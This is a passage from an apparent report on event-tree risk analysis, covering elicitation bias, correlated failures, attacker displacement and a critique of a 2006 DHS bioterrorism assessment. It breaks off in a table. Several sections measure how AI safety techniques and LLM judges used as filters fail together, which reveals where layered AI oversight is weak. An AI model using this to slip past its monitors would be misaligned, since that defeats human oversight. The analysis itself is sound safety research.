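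This matters for event trees because most forks have two branches, so an even division is 50%. Suppose experts' answers fall a fifth of the way from their considered view to 50%. They will then give 82% for a step they consider 90% likely, and 18% for one they consider 10% likely. Ten steps at 90% multiply to 35%, but the reported figures multiply to 14%. Three steps at 10% multiply to 0.1%, but the reported figures multiply to 0.6%. The same habit therefore makes a chain of likely steps look too unlikely and a chain of unlikely steps look too likely. Analysts can find out how much this affects the total by asking different experts about versions of the tree that are divided differently.

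### The multiple-stage fallacy

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, calls a related problem the "multiple-stage fallacy". Anyone can make an outcome look improbable by listing many required stages and giving each a modest-looking probability. Ten stages at 0.8 multiply to 11%, ten at 0.9 to 35%, and ten at 0.99 to 90%. Few people could justify choosing 0.8 over 0.9 for a single stage, yet making that choice at all ten changes the result threefold.

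Yudkowsky's example was a 2015 article by the statistician Nate Silver, who described six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave each stage a 50% chance, for a total of about 2%. Trump won the nomination the next year. Yudkowsky identified three errors in arguments of this kind. People don't raise the later probabilities enough after supposing that the earlier stages went well, they avoid probabilities close to 1, and they forget other ways to reach the same outcome.

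The first error can make an estimate far too low. Suppose a candidate is equally likely to be strong or weak, and that a strong candidate passes each of six stages with probability 0.9 and a weak one with probability 0.1. The chance of passing the first stage is 50%. Anyone who passes it is probably strong, so the chance of then passing the second is 82%, and the chance of passing the third after the first two is 89%. The chance of passing all six is 27%, but using 50% for every stage would give 1.6%.

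Silver's article doesn't prove the case by itself, since events with a 2% probability do sometimes happen. The chain rule is also exact, so a low total can only be wrong because a probability is too low or a route is missing, and a critic should be able to say which. Calling an argument a multiple-stage fallacy doesn't show that its stages are likely, and ten conditions that really have a 50% chance each do make an outcome rare.

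People can also err in the other direction, by overestimating the chance that a series of likely events will all happen. In a 1973 study by Maya Bar-Hillel, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, putting each marble back, rather than once from a bag that was half red. The first bet wins 48% of the time and the second 50%. Most people also preferred the single draw to a bet on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red, which wins 52% of the time. They underestimated the chance that at least one of several unlikely events would happen. Someone who judges the probability of a catastrophe as a whole can therefore overestimate a pathway with many conditions, and multiplying the conditional probabilities helps to avoid this error.

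### Narrow questions or the final risk

If splitting a probability into steps might distort the estimate, an analyst could ask experts for the overall probability instead of using an event tree. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* did this for human-caused epidemics. Its 46 experts and 22 forecasters estimated the annual risk, then estimated it again supposing that AI had certain capabilities or that certain safeguards were in place.

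Murray and colleagues, of the research organisation SaferAI, chose to ask experts narrow questions about each step. In 2026 a critic challenged this choice in an online discussion with SaferAI's researchers. The critic expected cyber security experts to estimate the damage better if they were told about an AI model and asked how much harm it would do. An expert answering that question can allow for things the tree leaves out, such as a very profitable kind of attack drawing many more attackers, or heavy losses pushing defenders to improve. The critic thought omissions this large mattered more than precise figures for the steps.

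The SaferAI researchers replied that experts in their workshops found narrow questions easier to reason about and easier to agree on. The critic thought agreement was a bad reason to prefer them. Experts who agree about every step but disagree about the total must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model drawn by the organisers hides that disagreement. The researchers answered that people who give different totals may be imagining different attacks, whereas narrow questions get them all to consider the same one. That is a fair point, but it doesn't answer the critic's objection, because experts can agree about one attack in a model that leaves out most of the danger.

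The researchers' better argument was that they wanted to know where the risk comes from as well as how large it is. A direct estimate of the total risk doesn't show which step an intervention should target. The epidemic study asked for the total risk with and without a safeguard. This gives an estimate of that safeguard's effect but no way to check it, and each new safeguard needs another round of questions.

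They also cited older work as evidence that splitting improves estimates: a 1988 book by Anthony O'Hagan, a 1994 study by George Wright and colleagues, and a 1996 study by Don Kleinmuntz, Michael Fennema and Mark Peecher. They acknowledged that the evidence was old and might not apply to their kind of model. The 1996 study in particular is about a different kind of splitting. It concerns conditioned assessment, in which people judge an event under each of several background circumstances and the analyst takes a weighted average:

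P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B).

At the facility, this means judging a thief's chance of escaping notice with a stock count and without one. Averaging the two figures lets their errors partly cancel. If counts happen half the time and each figure has an independent typical error of 10 percentage points, the average has a typical error of 7 points. But errors accumulate when probabilities are multiplied along a route. If four steps each have an independent typical error of 30% of their value, the product has a typical error of 64% of its value. Evidence that conditioning helps is therefore weak support for multiplying a long chain of probabilities.

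In a 1994 study closer to this case, Donald MacGregor and Scott Armstrong had 280 people estimate quantities either directly or by estimating parts and multiplying them. Multiplying improved accuracy when the quantity was extreme and people were very uncertain about it, but otherwise often made the estimate worse. A direct guess at a very small or very large number can easily be wrong by a factor of ten, so even a product with a 64% error may be an improvement. Catastrophe probabilities are extreme and uncertain, which favours splitting them, but the study used quantities with known answers rather than chains of conditional probabilities. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop were sceptical of very detailed models because poor data can make the extra precision an illusion.

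The SaferAI researchers said they would like to ask both kinds of question and use the direct answers to correct the detailed model, but lacked the time and money. Comparing the answers takes little work for a small tree. Suppose an expert has estimated every branch at the facility, and the original two routes give a total of 0.0014 a year, or about one catastrophe in 700 years. Asked for the total directly, the expert says one in 100 years. The analyst can then ask which branch's probability is too low or which route is missing. The expert might remember the delivery trucks, which would raise the tree's total to 0.0019. If the expert accepts every branch and can't name another route, the two answers are inconsistent and the expert has to revise one of them.

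## Steps and safeguards that fail together

Multiplying accurate rates for every step can still give a badly wrong result, because the chain rule requires each probability to be conditional on what has already happened. Suppose the facility has an alarm on the vault and a camera in the corridor, and each misses 10% of intruders. If their failures are independent, 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of intruders get past both.

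Now suppose both run on the same power supply, which is down during 5% of break-ins. If each device still misses 10% overall, it must miss a smaller share x when the power is on:

0.05 + 0.95x = 0.10, and so x = 0.0526.

Together, the alarm and the camera miss 0.05 + 0.95x² = 0.0526, or about 5.3% of intruders (the match with x is a coincidence). That is more than five times the 1% expected if they failed independently, yet a test of either device alone would still show a 10% miss rate. The probability that the camera fails, given that the alarm has failed, is 0.0526/0.1, or 53%, and this is the correct number for that branch of the tree.

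For any two checks that each fail with probability q,

P(both fail) = q² + ρ × q(1 − q),

where ρ is the correlation between their failures. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. Here it is 0.47, but a much weaker correlation also matters when failures are rare. If each check fails 1% of the time, a correlation of 0.1 makes a double failure 11 times as likely.

### Differences among actors

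Steps can also depend on each other because the same person attempts all of them, as with the strong and weak candidates in the discussion of the multiple-stage fallacy. The table uses the same success rates for 1,000 actors who must each complete three steps. Half are skilled and have a 0.9 chance of success at each step, while the rest have a 0.1 chance.

| Stage | Skilled actors left | Unskilled actors left | Branch probability | Skilled share of those left |
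|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 500 | 500 | – | 50% |
| After step 1 | 450 | 50 | 0.50 | 90% |
| After step 2 | 405 | 5 | 0.82 | 98.8% |
| After step 3 | 364.5 | 0.5 | 0.89 | 99.9% |

Multiplying the average success rate of 50% over three steps gives 12.5%, but the true figure is 36.5%. The error shrinks quickly as people's success rates get closer together. With rates of 60% and 40%, the true figure is 14%.

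When an intervention changes the mix of actors, the analyst has to raise the probabilities on the later branches, as with the locks that kept out unskilled thieves. If those probabilities are left unchanged, a measure that stops every unskilled actor at the first step appears to cut the total by 10%, but the actual cut is about 0.1%.

The same arithmetic applies to a single AI model whose ability is unknown. Jackson and colleagues point out that AI capabilities tend to be correlated, so a model that is good at writing malware is probably good at avoiding detection too. They add that most current risk models still treat their parameters as independent, and that this assumption is rarely justified.

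Dependence can also lower the overall probability. Suppose half of all thieves break in loudly, getting in 90% of the time but escaping notice only 10% of the time, and the other half break in quietly, with those figures reversed. Both averages are 50%, which multiply to 25%, but only 9% of thieves get in unnoticed.

### The beta-factor model

Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several components fail because of something they share. According to the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, common-cause events in a plant model represent potentially significant dependencies whose mechanisms the event and fault trees don't show explicitly. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, divide the shared cause into a root cause and a coupling factor, which is whatever exposes several components to that root cause. If a technician sets two sensors wrongly, the mistake is the root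 cause, and having the same technician for both is the coupling factor. Better training would make the mistake rarer, and using a different technician for each sensor would make it less likely to affect both.

The most common model of such failures is the beta-factor model, which K. N. Fleming introduced in 1975. It splits a component's failure rate λ into an independent part and a common-cause part λ_c, and defines

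β = λ_c / λ,

the share of a component's failures that come from a common cause. For n checks that each fail with a small probability q, the probability that all of them fail is then approximately

βq + [(1 − β)q]ⁿ.

With q at 10%, the results are:

| β | Two checks all fail | Three checks all fail | Ten checks all fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% |
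| 0.1 | 1.8% | 1.1% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 5.3% | 5.0% | 5% |

The first term doesn't shrink as checks are added. Dung and Mai (2025) used the same numbers in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* for ten AI safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if independent and one time in ten if perfectly correlated. The table shows that even a small share of common-cause failures removes most of the benefit. If only 1% of failures have a common cause, all ten checks fail together one time in 1,000, ten million times as often as if they were independent.

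The model assumes that a common cause disables every component. This is too pessimistic when a cause affects only some of them, and other models allow for partial failures. A β of zero doesn't guarantee independence. Suppose two alarms each develop hidden faults at a rate of 0.2 a year, and a technician tests and repairs both every January. On average, each has about a 10% chance of being out of order, and multiplying these averages gives a 1% chance that both are. But they are both most likely to be faulty in December, just before the test, so the chance that both are faulty actually averages (λτ)²/3, or 1.3%, where λ is the fault rate and τ is the time between tests. Testing one in January and the other in July would reduce it to about 0.8% without extra tests.

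Analysts get β from failure records, expert judgement or a checklist. A checklist that Humphreys proposed in 1987 grades eight features, such as physical separation and staff training, and gives a β from 0.30 for the worst grades to about 0.001 for the best. Another, in the safety standard IEC 61508, has 37 questions and gives sensors a β between 0.01 and 0.1. Rausand and Lundteigen report criticism that its scores seem arbitrary and that improving one or two answers doesn't change β. An analyst therefore can't use it to compare small improvements, even if the β it gives is reasonable.

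### Dependence between human errors

People who check each other's work can share a misleading document, a deadline or a belief that their colleague is reliable. The Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP), which nuclear analysts have used since the early 1980s, has five levels of dependence between one error and the next. A person makes an error with probability k when nothing has gone wrong before. The higher the level of dependence, the more likely that person is to make an error after an earlier failure. The table assumes that k is 10% and that the first person also fails 10% of the time.

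| Dependence | Second failure, given the first | Result for k = 10% | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | k | 10% | 1% |
| Low | (1 + 19k)/20 | 14.5% | 1.5% |
| Moderate | (1 + 6k)/7 | 22.9% | 2.3% |
| High | (1 + k)/2 | 55% | 5.5% |
| Complete | 1 | 100% | 10% |

Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, combined the five formulas into one:

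P(second fails | first failed) = a + (1 − a)k,

where a, the degree of dependence, is 0%, 5%, 14.3%, 50% or 100%. When both people have the same failure rate, a equals the correlation ρ. The alarm and camera, at 47%, were therefore close to high dependence.

The formula also implies that a second person, however careful, misses at least 5% of the first person's errors, even at low dependence. Two people who each err once in 1,000 tries would both err once in a million tries if they were independent, but about once in 20,000 at low dependence.

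The values of a have no documented basis. The THERP handbook recommended revising them when data became available, but Yang and Park note that analysts have kept using them for over four decades. Yang and Park estimated a from errors that student operators made while starting up a simulated reactor. For eight pairs of actions, the estimates ranged from 20% to 100%. The data are weak, because six of the eight estimates rest on a single student who failed at both actions, and any pair without a double failure would have given an estimate of zero. Still, the results suggest that dependence varies too much for one standard level to suit every pair.

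With IDHEAS-DEP, a newer NRC method, the analyst assesses how the first failure changes the context for the next action. The analyst starts by looking for relationships between the two failures and deciding whether they are independent, completely dependent or somewhere in between. This suits an event tree better because it gives the analyst a reason for raising the probability of the second failure.

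### When a second check adds protection

A second reviewer's value depends on how often they catch what the first one missed. If the first reviewer misses 10% of problems, a second reviewer with the same miss rate and high dependence on the first would leave 5.5% undetected. An independent second reviewer who misses 30% would leave only 3%. Dung and Mai similarly argue that research should often favour AI safety techniques that fail in different circumstances over more reliable ones that share weaknesses.

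A theoretical analysis compared seven safety techniques with seven conditions that could defeat them, and tentatively concluded that the techniques share many of these conditions. For example, a company that won't accept slower or less capable systems for the sake of safety might drop several techniques at once. The analysis didn't measure any correlations between the techniques' failures.

There are measurements for AI models that act as judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide how pairs of sentences were logically related, and compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. On 1,000 items, all nine were wrong 51 times, when independent judges with the same error rates would have been expected to do so less than once. When the nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Kohli summarised the overlap with the effective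 number of independent votes:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.2.

Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. Kohli found that differences in difficulty between items explained only a small part of the lost accuracy. When the judges serve as a safeguard, it hardly matters why they fail together, because the problem gets through either way.

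More capable judges aren't necessarily more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 comparisons between a better and a worse response. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56. At an 8% error rate, that correlation means that when one judge is wrong, a second is also wrong about 60% of the time, slightly more often than under high dependence in THERP.

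Choosing models from different companies didn't help much. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three of Google's. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) did find that judges overrated models from their own provider most, so using another company's model is still a sensible precaution, though it doesn't justify multiplying the error rates.

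Weaker models' errors were more independent. The correlation between the errors of a leading model and those of a smaller, openly available one averaged 0.07, and adding five smaller models to six leading ones raised the effective number of votes from 1.9 to 3.8. But a majority vote of this mixed group was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok alone. Weak judges can outvote good ones in a majority vote, so they may be more useful where any single objection stops a request, although that increases false alarms. If two filters each block 5% of harmless requests, together they block almost 10% when those errors are independent and 5% when they always coincide.

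The most direct test is to give the second reviewer problems that the first one missed. This can take many planted problems, because a first reviewer with a 10% miss rate has to see about 300 to miss 30. The second reviewer should not see the first one's verdict unless they will see it in practice. Adding a second reviewer can even let more problems through if the first becomes less careful because someone else will look. If the first reviewer's miss rate rises from 10% to 20%, and the second misses 55% of those problems, 11% of all problems get through, compared with 10% for one careful reviewer.

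### Four ways to model dependence

An analyst who assumes the steps are independent needs n probabilities for one route through n yes-or-no steps. The table gives the number of extra values each way of modelling dependence requires.

| Method | Extra values, five steps | Extra values, ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Make each branch probability conditional | 0 | 0 |
| Add one shared cause that affects every step | 6 | 11 |
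| Bayesian network, each step depending on the one before | 4 | 9 |
| Bayesian network, each step depending on all earlier ones | 26 | 1,013 |
| Copula with a correlation for each pair | 10 | 45 |

Explicit conditioning takes the analyst the least effort because the expert does the extra work. For the alarm and camera, the analyst asks the expert how often the camera misses intruders whom the alarm has already missed, and enters 0.53 instead of 0.1. This gives the correct baseline but doesn't show why the probability is high. If the manager installs a backup battery, the analyst can't calculate the new value from 0.1 and 0.53.

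Adding the shared cause as a branch solves that. The first fork becomes "power on or off", and each device gets a separate miss rate for each case. A perfect backup battery would cut double misses from 5.3% to 0.28%, while halving each device's miss rate when the power is on would cut them only to 5.1%. The shared supply is therefore by far the better target, which the 10% rates alone don't show. The analyst should then leave power failures out of β to avoid counting them twice. The 5% chance that the power is off also holds only if thieves don't wait for a power cut.

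A Bayesian network is worth the effort when several shared causes overlap, such as a power supply that serves two devices and a technician who maintains one of those devices and a third one. The effort depends on how many arrows the analyst draws. Standard networks can't contain loops, so Jackson and colleagues warn that they are poorly suited to systems in which two sides keep reacting to each other.

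A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a joint one without changing any of them. In the normal copula, a common choice, each check has a hidden score that follows a bell curve. A check with a 10% chance of failure fails when its score falls in the lowest 10%. The analyst sets a correlation for each pair of scores. Jackson and colleagues note that the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of parameters, from 10 pairs for five parameters to 45 for ten.

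These correlations are easy to misuse. The hidden scores need a correlation of about 0.76 to reproduce the 5.3% chance that the alarm and camera both fail. An analyst who instead entered 0.47, the correlation between the failures themselves, would get only 3.1%. Even a normal copula that gives the right probability for every pair can underestimate the chance that a larger group fails together. For ten devices on the same power supply, it gives about 1.3%, when the correct figure is 5%.

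Hossain and colleagues found a similar problem when they changed the reference answers so that a group of judges with the same bias was wrong together more often. The average correlation between all the judges' votes fell from 0.22 to 0.07, and the effective number of votes rose from 3.4 to 6.0, while the accuracy of the majority decisions they kept fell to 79%. A single average correlation can therefore make a panel look more independent as it becomes less reliable.

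Jackson and colleagues caution that the extra parameters may be so uncertain that they defeat the purpose of modelling dependence. A simpler first step is to calculate the total twice, once with independent failures and once with complete dependence. If two checks each miss 10% of cases, both miss the same case 1% of the time under independence and 10% of the time under complete dependence. If the same intervention ranks first under both assumptions and at a few values between them, the analyst doesn't need to determine the exact correlation.

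## Attackers who change route

A new lock can make a thief choose another way in, whereas a backup battery doesn't make a power supply fail in a new way. If a branch represents a person's choice, its probability depends on the defences that person faced. Adding a defence can therefore change the probabilities even at forks it doesn't directly affect.

Suppose 80% of attackers use a popular route that succeeds 10% of the time, and 20% use another route that succeeds 9% of the time. The overall success rate is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 9% = 9.8%. A new defence halves success on the popular route. If attackers keep to the same routes, the overall rate falls to 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 9% = 5.8%, a cut of 41%. If they all switch to the other route, it falls only to 9%, a cut of 8%. In that case, even a defence that blocked the popular route completely would leave the overall rate at 9%.

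If a share s of the popular route's users switch, the average success rate in percent is 5.8 + 3.2s. Past records show how many attackers used each route but not how many would switch. To estimate that, the analyst has to know why attackers chose the popular route. If the other route needs a contact inside the target, most may be unable to switch, and some will give up. If they chose the popular route only because it worked slightly better, most will probably switch.

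Displacement can also leave the defender worse off. At the facility, one hijacking attempt in 400 ends in catastrophe, compared with one break-in attempt in 2,000. Better locks prevent 0.0005 catastrophes a year if outsiders keep trying to break in. But if one in nine of their attempts became a hijacking instead, the extra catastrophes on Route C would cancel the whole benefit, and any more switching would raise the total above the original 0.0019 a year. This can happen only because the thieves weren't already using their best route. If they had been, switching couldn't have improved their chances.

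### The 2008 review of a bioterrorism assessment

In 2006 the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) published an event-tree analysis that ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths terrorists might cause with them. DHS asked the National Research Council, which advises the US government on science, to review the method, and the council's committee of outside experts reported its findings in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (2008).

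The tree had 17 stages, from how often a group attacks, through the choice of target and agent, acquisition, production and transport, to the detection of the attack. Terrorists decided the outcome at 12 stages, and the other five were chances for the authorities to intercept or detect them. Experts supplied probabilities for all 17. The full tree could have had about a billion paths, so DHS analysed each agent separately. For each one, a computer drew 500 sets of branch probabilities from the experts' ranges and calculated the expected deaths. DHS then combined the results using the experts' probabilities for which agent terrorists would choose.

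The National Research Council's committee objected to treating terrorists' decisions as chance events. If scientists discovered that an agent was far deadlier than anyone had thought, the event tree's estimate of deaths would change, but the probability that terrorists would choose that agent would not. The committee wanted the analysis to calculate the probabilities of attackers' choices rather than take them as inputs. An expert would have to work through the attackers' entire decision to supply those probabilities directly, and the committee saw no evidence that anyone had done so.

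It also found plain mistakes. After one success, terrorists might attack again and again until someone stops them. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ, the expected number of successful attacks is

1 + λ + λ² + … = 1/(1 − λ),

which is 10 when λ is 0.9. The formula in the assessment, 1 + λ/(1 + λ)², gives 1.25. After the committee pointed out the error, the analysts proposed 1 + λ/(1 − λ)², which gives 91. The assessment multiplied the deaths from one attack by this number, so the error carried straight through to the result.

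DHS had also rescaled the results so that the agents' average risks added up to 1, and did not publish the number it divided by. The committee pointed out that a programme that cut deaths from every agent by two-thirds would not have changed any published figure. A ranking in this form can't show whether a defence that works against all the agents is worth its cost.

The committee made 13 recommendations, including that DHS stop rescaling the results, merge some of the stages, and ask experts for single probabilities instead of ranges. It also recommended that DHS explore models of terrorists as intelligent adversaries, in addition to event trees. The committee advised against basing decisions on the assessment until DHS had corrected the faults.

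DHS (2008) responded to the committee's draft with a technical review. When the final version came out, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated and actionable" recommendations in the updates it makes every two years. This left DHS free to decide which recommendations qualified.

### What attackers know and analysts don't

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended probabilistic methods in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). They argued that all probabilities are conditional on what the assessor knows, and that in this respect terrorism is no different from natural hazards or engineered systems. They proposed expected consequences as a useful first indicator of risk:

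risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequence of success.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, replied that terrorists can respond to the assessment itself. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who has seen the list might pick the third because the defender is probably ready for the first two and the last two look too hard. The two attacks ranked most likely would then have zero probability. Another attacker might pick whichever attack the defender rates most likely to succeed, which would make even a random ranking come true.

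Keeping the assessment secret doesn't solve the problem, because attackers can do their own research. In Brown and Cox's example, plan A has a 30% chance of success and plan B a 60% chance, and either would kill a million people. The defender can reduce the deaths from one plan to 100,000, or from each to 200,000. The attackers care only about succeeding, so they choose the plan more likely to work. The table gives the expected deaths under two defences.

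| What attackers can find out before choosing | Chance they try A | Chance they try B | Expected deaths, B defended heavily | Expected deaths, both defended lightly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing that changes their choice | 0% | 100% | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 40% | 60% | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 30% | 42% | 342,000 | 144,000 |

In the second row, for example, attackers have a 60% chance of learning that B will work, in which case they use it. Otherwise they try A, which succeeds 30% of the time. With B defended heavily, that gives 0.6 × 100,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 1,000,000 = 180,000 expected deaths.

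A defender who assumes that attackers know only the 30% and 60% will put everything into B, which is the worse choice in the last two rows. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimisation, which here means choosing the defence with the lowest expected deaths in its worst row. The light defence of both plans meets that test. It results in 60,000 extra expected deaths if attackers can't learn anything useful, and the defender has to decide whether the protection justifies them.

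They also call the last row the lowest risk to the defender, because attackers who learn that neither plan would work stay at home. That row does have the fewest attacks, but not the fewest deaths. Without any defence, 72% of cases end in a successful attack in both the second and third rows, compared with 60% in the first. The attackers who stay at home would have failed anyway, so their decision doesn't prevent any successful attacks.

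Another of their examples uses invented records of past attacks of two types.

| Attackers | Type A attacks that succeeded | Type B attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Type B works about twice as well as type A for both groups. It looks weaker in the bottom row only because ordinary attackers made nearly all the type B attempts, so a defender who could see only that row would protect against type A. The storage sites that inspectors visited most often had the same kind of misleading total. If better defences against type A pushed everyone to type B, and each group kept its success rate, overall success would rise from 29% to 49%. The elite attackers' 91% success rate with type B comes from only 11 attacks, but even the lower end of its 95%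 Wilson interval, 62%, is above their 50% rate with type A.

Ezell objected that intelligence analysts do consider what terrorists know, and that nobody had shown that methods tried on toy examples would work at full scale. Brown and Cox (2011), in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*, answered that analysts can't consider knowledge they don't have, and that one small counterexample is enough to disprove a general claim. The counterexamples show that the method can recommend the wrong defence, but not how often it would in practice.

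Ezell and colleagues are right that a defender can assign a probability to an attacker's choice, even without knowing what the attacker knows. An analyst who thinks each row of the table on plans A and B is equally likely can average the rows, which gives 194,000 expected deaths with B defended heavily and 136,000 with both defended lightly. This ordinary use of conditional probability correctly favours defending both lightly. Analysts go wrong when they leave out what attackers might learn, or keep the old probabilities after the defences change. Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model an attacker's future information, but they complain that standard assessments don't.

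### Models in which the attacker chooses

The National Research Council's committee described three alternatives to assigning probabilities to attackers' choices. One is a decision tree, which has the same layout as an event tree but assumes that attackers take the branch with the highest expected damage whenever they have a choice. Other forks, such as whether the police intercept a shipment, still have probabilities. The committee thought a decision tree would be fairly quick to build because DHS could reuse much of its event tree.

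A defender-attacker-defender model has three moves. The defender invests, the attacker sees the investments and picks the most damaging attack, and the defender then limits the damage with whatever is already in place. The defender looks for the plan d that minimises

the largest value, over all attacks a, of damage(d, a) − mitigation(d, a),

where the mitigation is the best that plan d allows against attack a.

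A simple case needs only the first two moves. Suppose the money that took five percentage points off the popular route's success rate could be divided between the two routes, at the same cost per point. If x points go to the popular route, the planner makes the routes equally hard:

10 − x = 9 − (5 − x), and so x = 3.

Both routes then succeed 7% of the time, so it no longer matters which one attackers choose. Concentrating on the popular route gives 5.8% if attackers keep their habits and 9% if everyone switches. The split is better when more than three-eighths of the popular route's users would switch, so the planner needs only a rough idea of how many would.

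The third alternative, a game-theoretic model, allows for uncertainty about the payoffs. A computer solves the game many times with different payoffs and counts how often each choice is best, so analysts don't overlook a threat that is nearly as bad as the worst one.

| Method | How it treats attackers' choices | What the analyst has to know |
|---|---|---|
| Event tree | Experts give each choice a probability | How likely each choice is, estimated again for every new defence |
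| Decision tree | Attackers take the branch with the most expected damage | Attackers' aims and options, and the odds as they see them |
| Defender-attacker-defender model | Attackers respond to visible defences, within their means | Damage for every pairing of a defence plan with an attack, what mitigation could achieve, and both sides' budgets and technical limits |
| Game with uncertain payoffs | Attackers' best choice varies with the payoffs | A range of payoffs for every pairing |

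All three replace questions about what attackers will do with questions about what they want and can do, which aren't always easier to answer. Brown and Cox cite Philip Tetlock's research as evidence that experts predict what political actors will do slightly less accurately than random guessing, so they may misjudge attackers' aims too.

The committee answers that assuming the worst is safe, because attackers who want something other than the most deaths will cause no more deaths than the model predicts. This holds only for attacks the analyst has listed, and only if the damage figures are right. Using a worst-case model may also lead to spending on defenses against an attack that nobody would attempt. And because the model assumes that an attack takes place, it gives no yearly frequency to compare with accidents or other risks.

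Red teaming, in which people play attackers who have limited resources and information, is a relatively cheap way to find attacks missing from the list. The committee recommended it for this purpose but noted that it doesn't directly help with choosing between defences. The 1988 bombing of Pan Am Flight 103 illustrates the kind of weak link such an exercise might find. By the committee's account, terrorists checked in the bag in Malta with an airline that had minimal security, and staff in Frankfurt and London passed it on without inspecting it because they assumed someone had inspected it at the start. A tree of attacks on London's airport alone might well have left out this route.

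### Defenders adapt too

Jackson and colleagues warn that an estimate can be too low or too high if it leaves out how attackers and defenders respond to each other. Ignoring displacement usually overstates the benefit of a defence. Assuming that defences stay fixed can overstate the danger from a new technology, because defenders will also respond to it.

Suppose criminals attack a type of system 20 times a year, and 5% of the attacks succeed. A new AI tool raises the success rate to 10%. If nobody reacts, the expected number of successes over five years rises from 5 to 10. If defenders repair the weakness after one year and the rate returns to 5%, the expected total is 2 + 4 × 1 = 6. The tool then adds one success instead of five, so a static estimate, which assumes no reaction, overstates its effect fivefold.

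The static estimate is still useful because it shows how much harm to expect if defenders do nothing. If they make the repair because of it, the estimate will later look like a false alarm. Similarly, an attacker who reads a ranking can make it wrong by changing route.

How much an analyst can assume defenders will adapt depends on what prompts them to do so. Defenders against frequent, modest attacks can learn from their losses. When a single successful attack would be a catastrophe, they have to learn from failed attempts, tests or warnings. A repair made after the first success comes too late to prevent that catastrophe, so it can't reduce the estimated probability of a first one. Attackers may also find a way around the repair.

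Judging by the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001, the committee expected any detected attack, successful or not, to change all the probabilities in the bioterrorism tree. Analysts would then have to estimate the key ones again and rerun the analysis. They can prepare for this by dividing the tree into periods and making each year's probabilities conditional on what happened the year before. In the example, suppose there is a 70% chance that defenders make a lasting repair after the first year, and otherwise they never do. The tool then adds an average of 1 + 0.3 × 4 = 2.2 successes over five years. Raising the chance of repair to 90% would reduce this to 1.4. The tree can therefore include a fork for whether defenders make a quick, lasting repair, and an intervention can change the probabilities at that fork.

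## Calculating and ranking the effects of interventions

The frequency of catastrophe along one route is f × p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. If an intervention multiplies one of these numbers by k and doesn't change the others, it multiplies the whole product by k. Halving any branch probability therefore halves the risk from that route, whatever the branch's starting value. On Route A, the risk halves if an intervention cuts the chance of gaining access from 10% to 5%, the chance of staying undetected from 50% to 25%, or the number of attempts from two a year to one.

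Cutting different probabilities by the same number of percentage points can reduce risk by different amounts. Taking five points off the probability of gaining access halves the risk from Route A, while taking five points off the probability of staying undetected lowers it by only a tenth. Lowering one probability by an amount d lowers the route's frequency by d times the product of all the other numbers, so a cut of a given size has the largest effect when the attacker is likely to succeed at the other steps. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues note, for example, that lowering c by 0.1 in the three-layer formula p = c × g × e lowers the probability of extinction by 0.1 × g × e.

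Halving some probabilities is much harder than halving others. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021) looks for a scale on which people should be willing to spend the same amount on each step down. One candidate is log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). Halving a probability of 2% lowers the log-odds by 0.70, halving 50% lowers them by 1.10, and halving 99% lowers them by 4.62. If each unit cost the same, halving 99% would therefore cost the most of the three. This fits the idea that a nearly certain step is hard to block, but real costs need not follow this curve. Log-odds are also a poor guide to the benefit, because lowering the rate by 0.001 catastrophes a year prevents the same number of catastrophes whatever the starting rate.

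### Interventions that reach several routes

When there are several routes, the effect also depends on how much of the risk passes through the branch. If an intervention lowers a branch probability by a fraction r, and the routes through that branch carry a share s of the total risk, the total falls by a fraction r × s. Better locks halve the chance that outsiders get access, and Route A carries 71% of the facility's original 0.0014 catastrophes a year, so the total falls by 36%, to 0.0009. If better monitoring halved the chance of staying undetected, from 0.5 to 0.25, for both outsiders and employees, the total would fall by 50%, to 0.0007, because all the risk on both routes passes through that step.

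If the monitoring worked only against outsiders, it would prevent 0.0005 catastrophes a year, the same as the locks, so its whole advantage comes from Route B. To match the monitoring's full effect, the locks would have to cut outsiders' access by 70%, to 3%. Even perfect locks would leave 0.0004 catastrophes a year.

### Interventions in combination

| Measures in place | Route A, per year | Route B, per year | Total | Risk removed |
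|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 | 0.0004 | 0.0014 | – |
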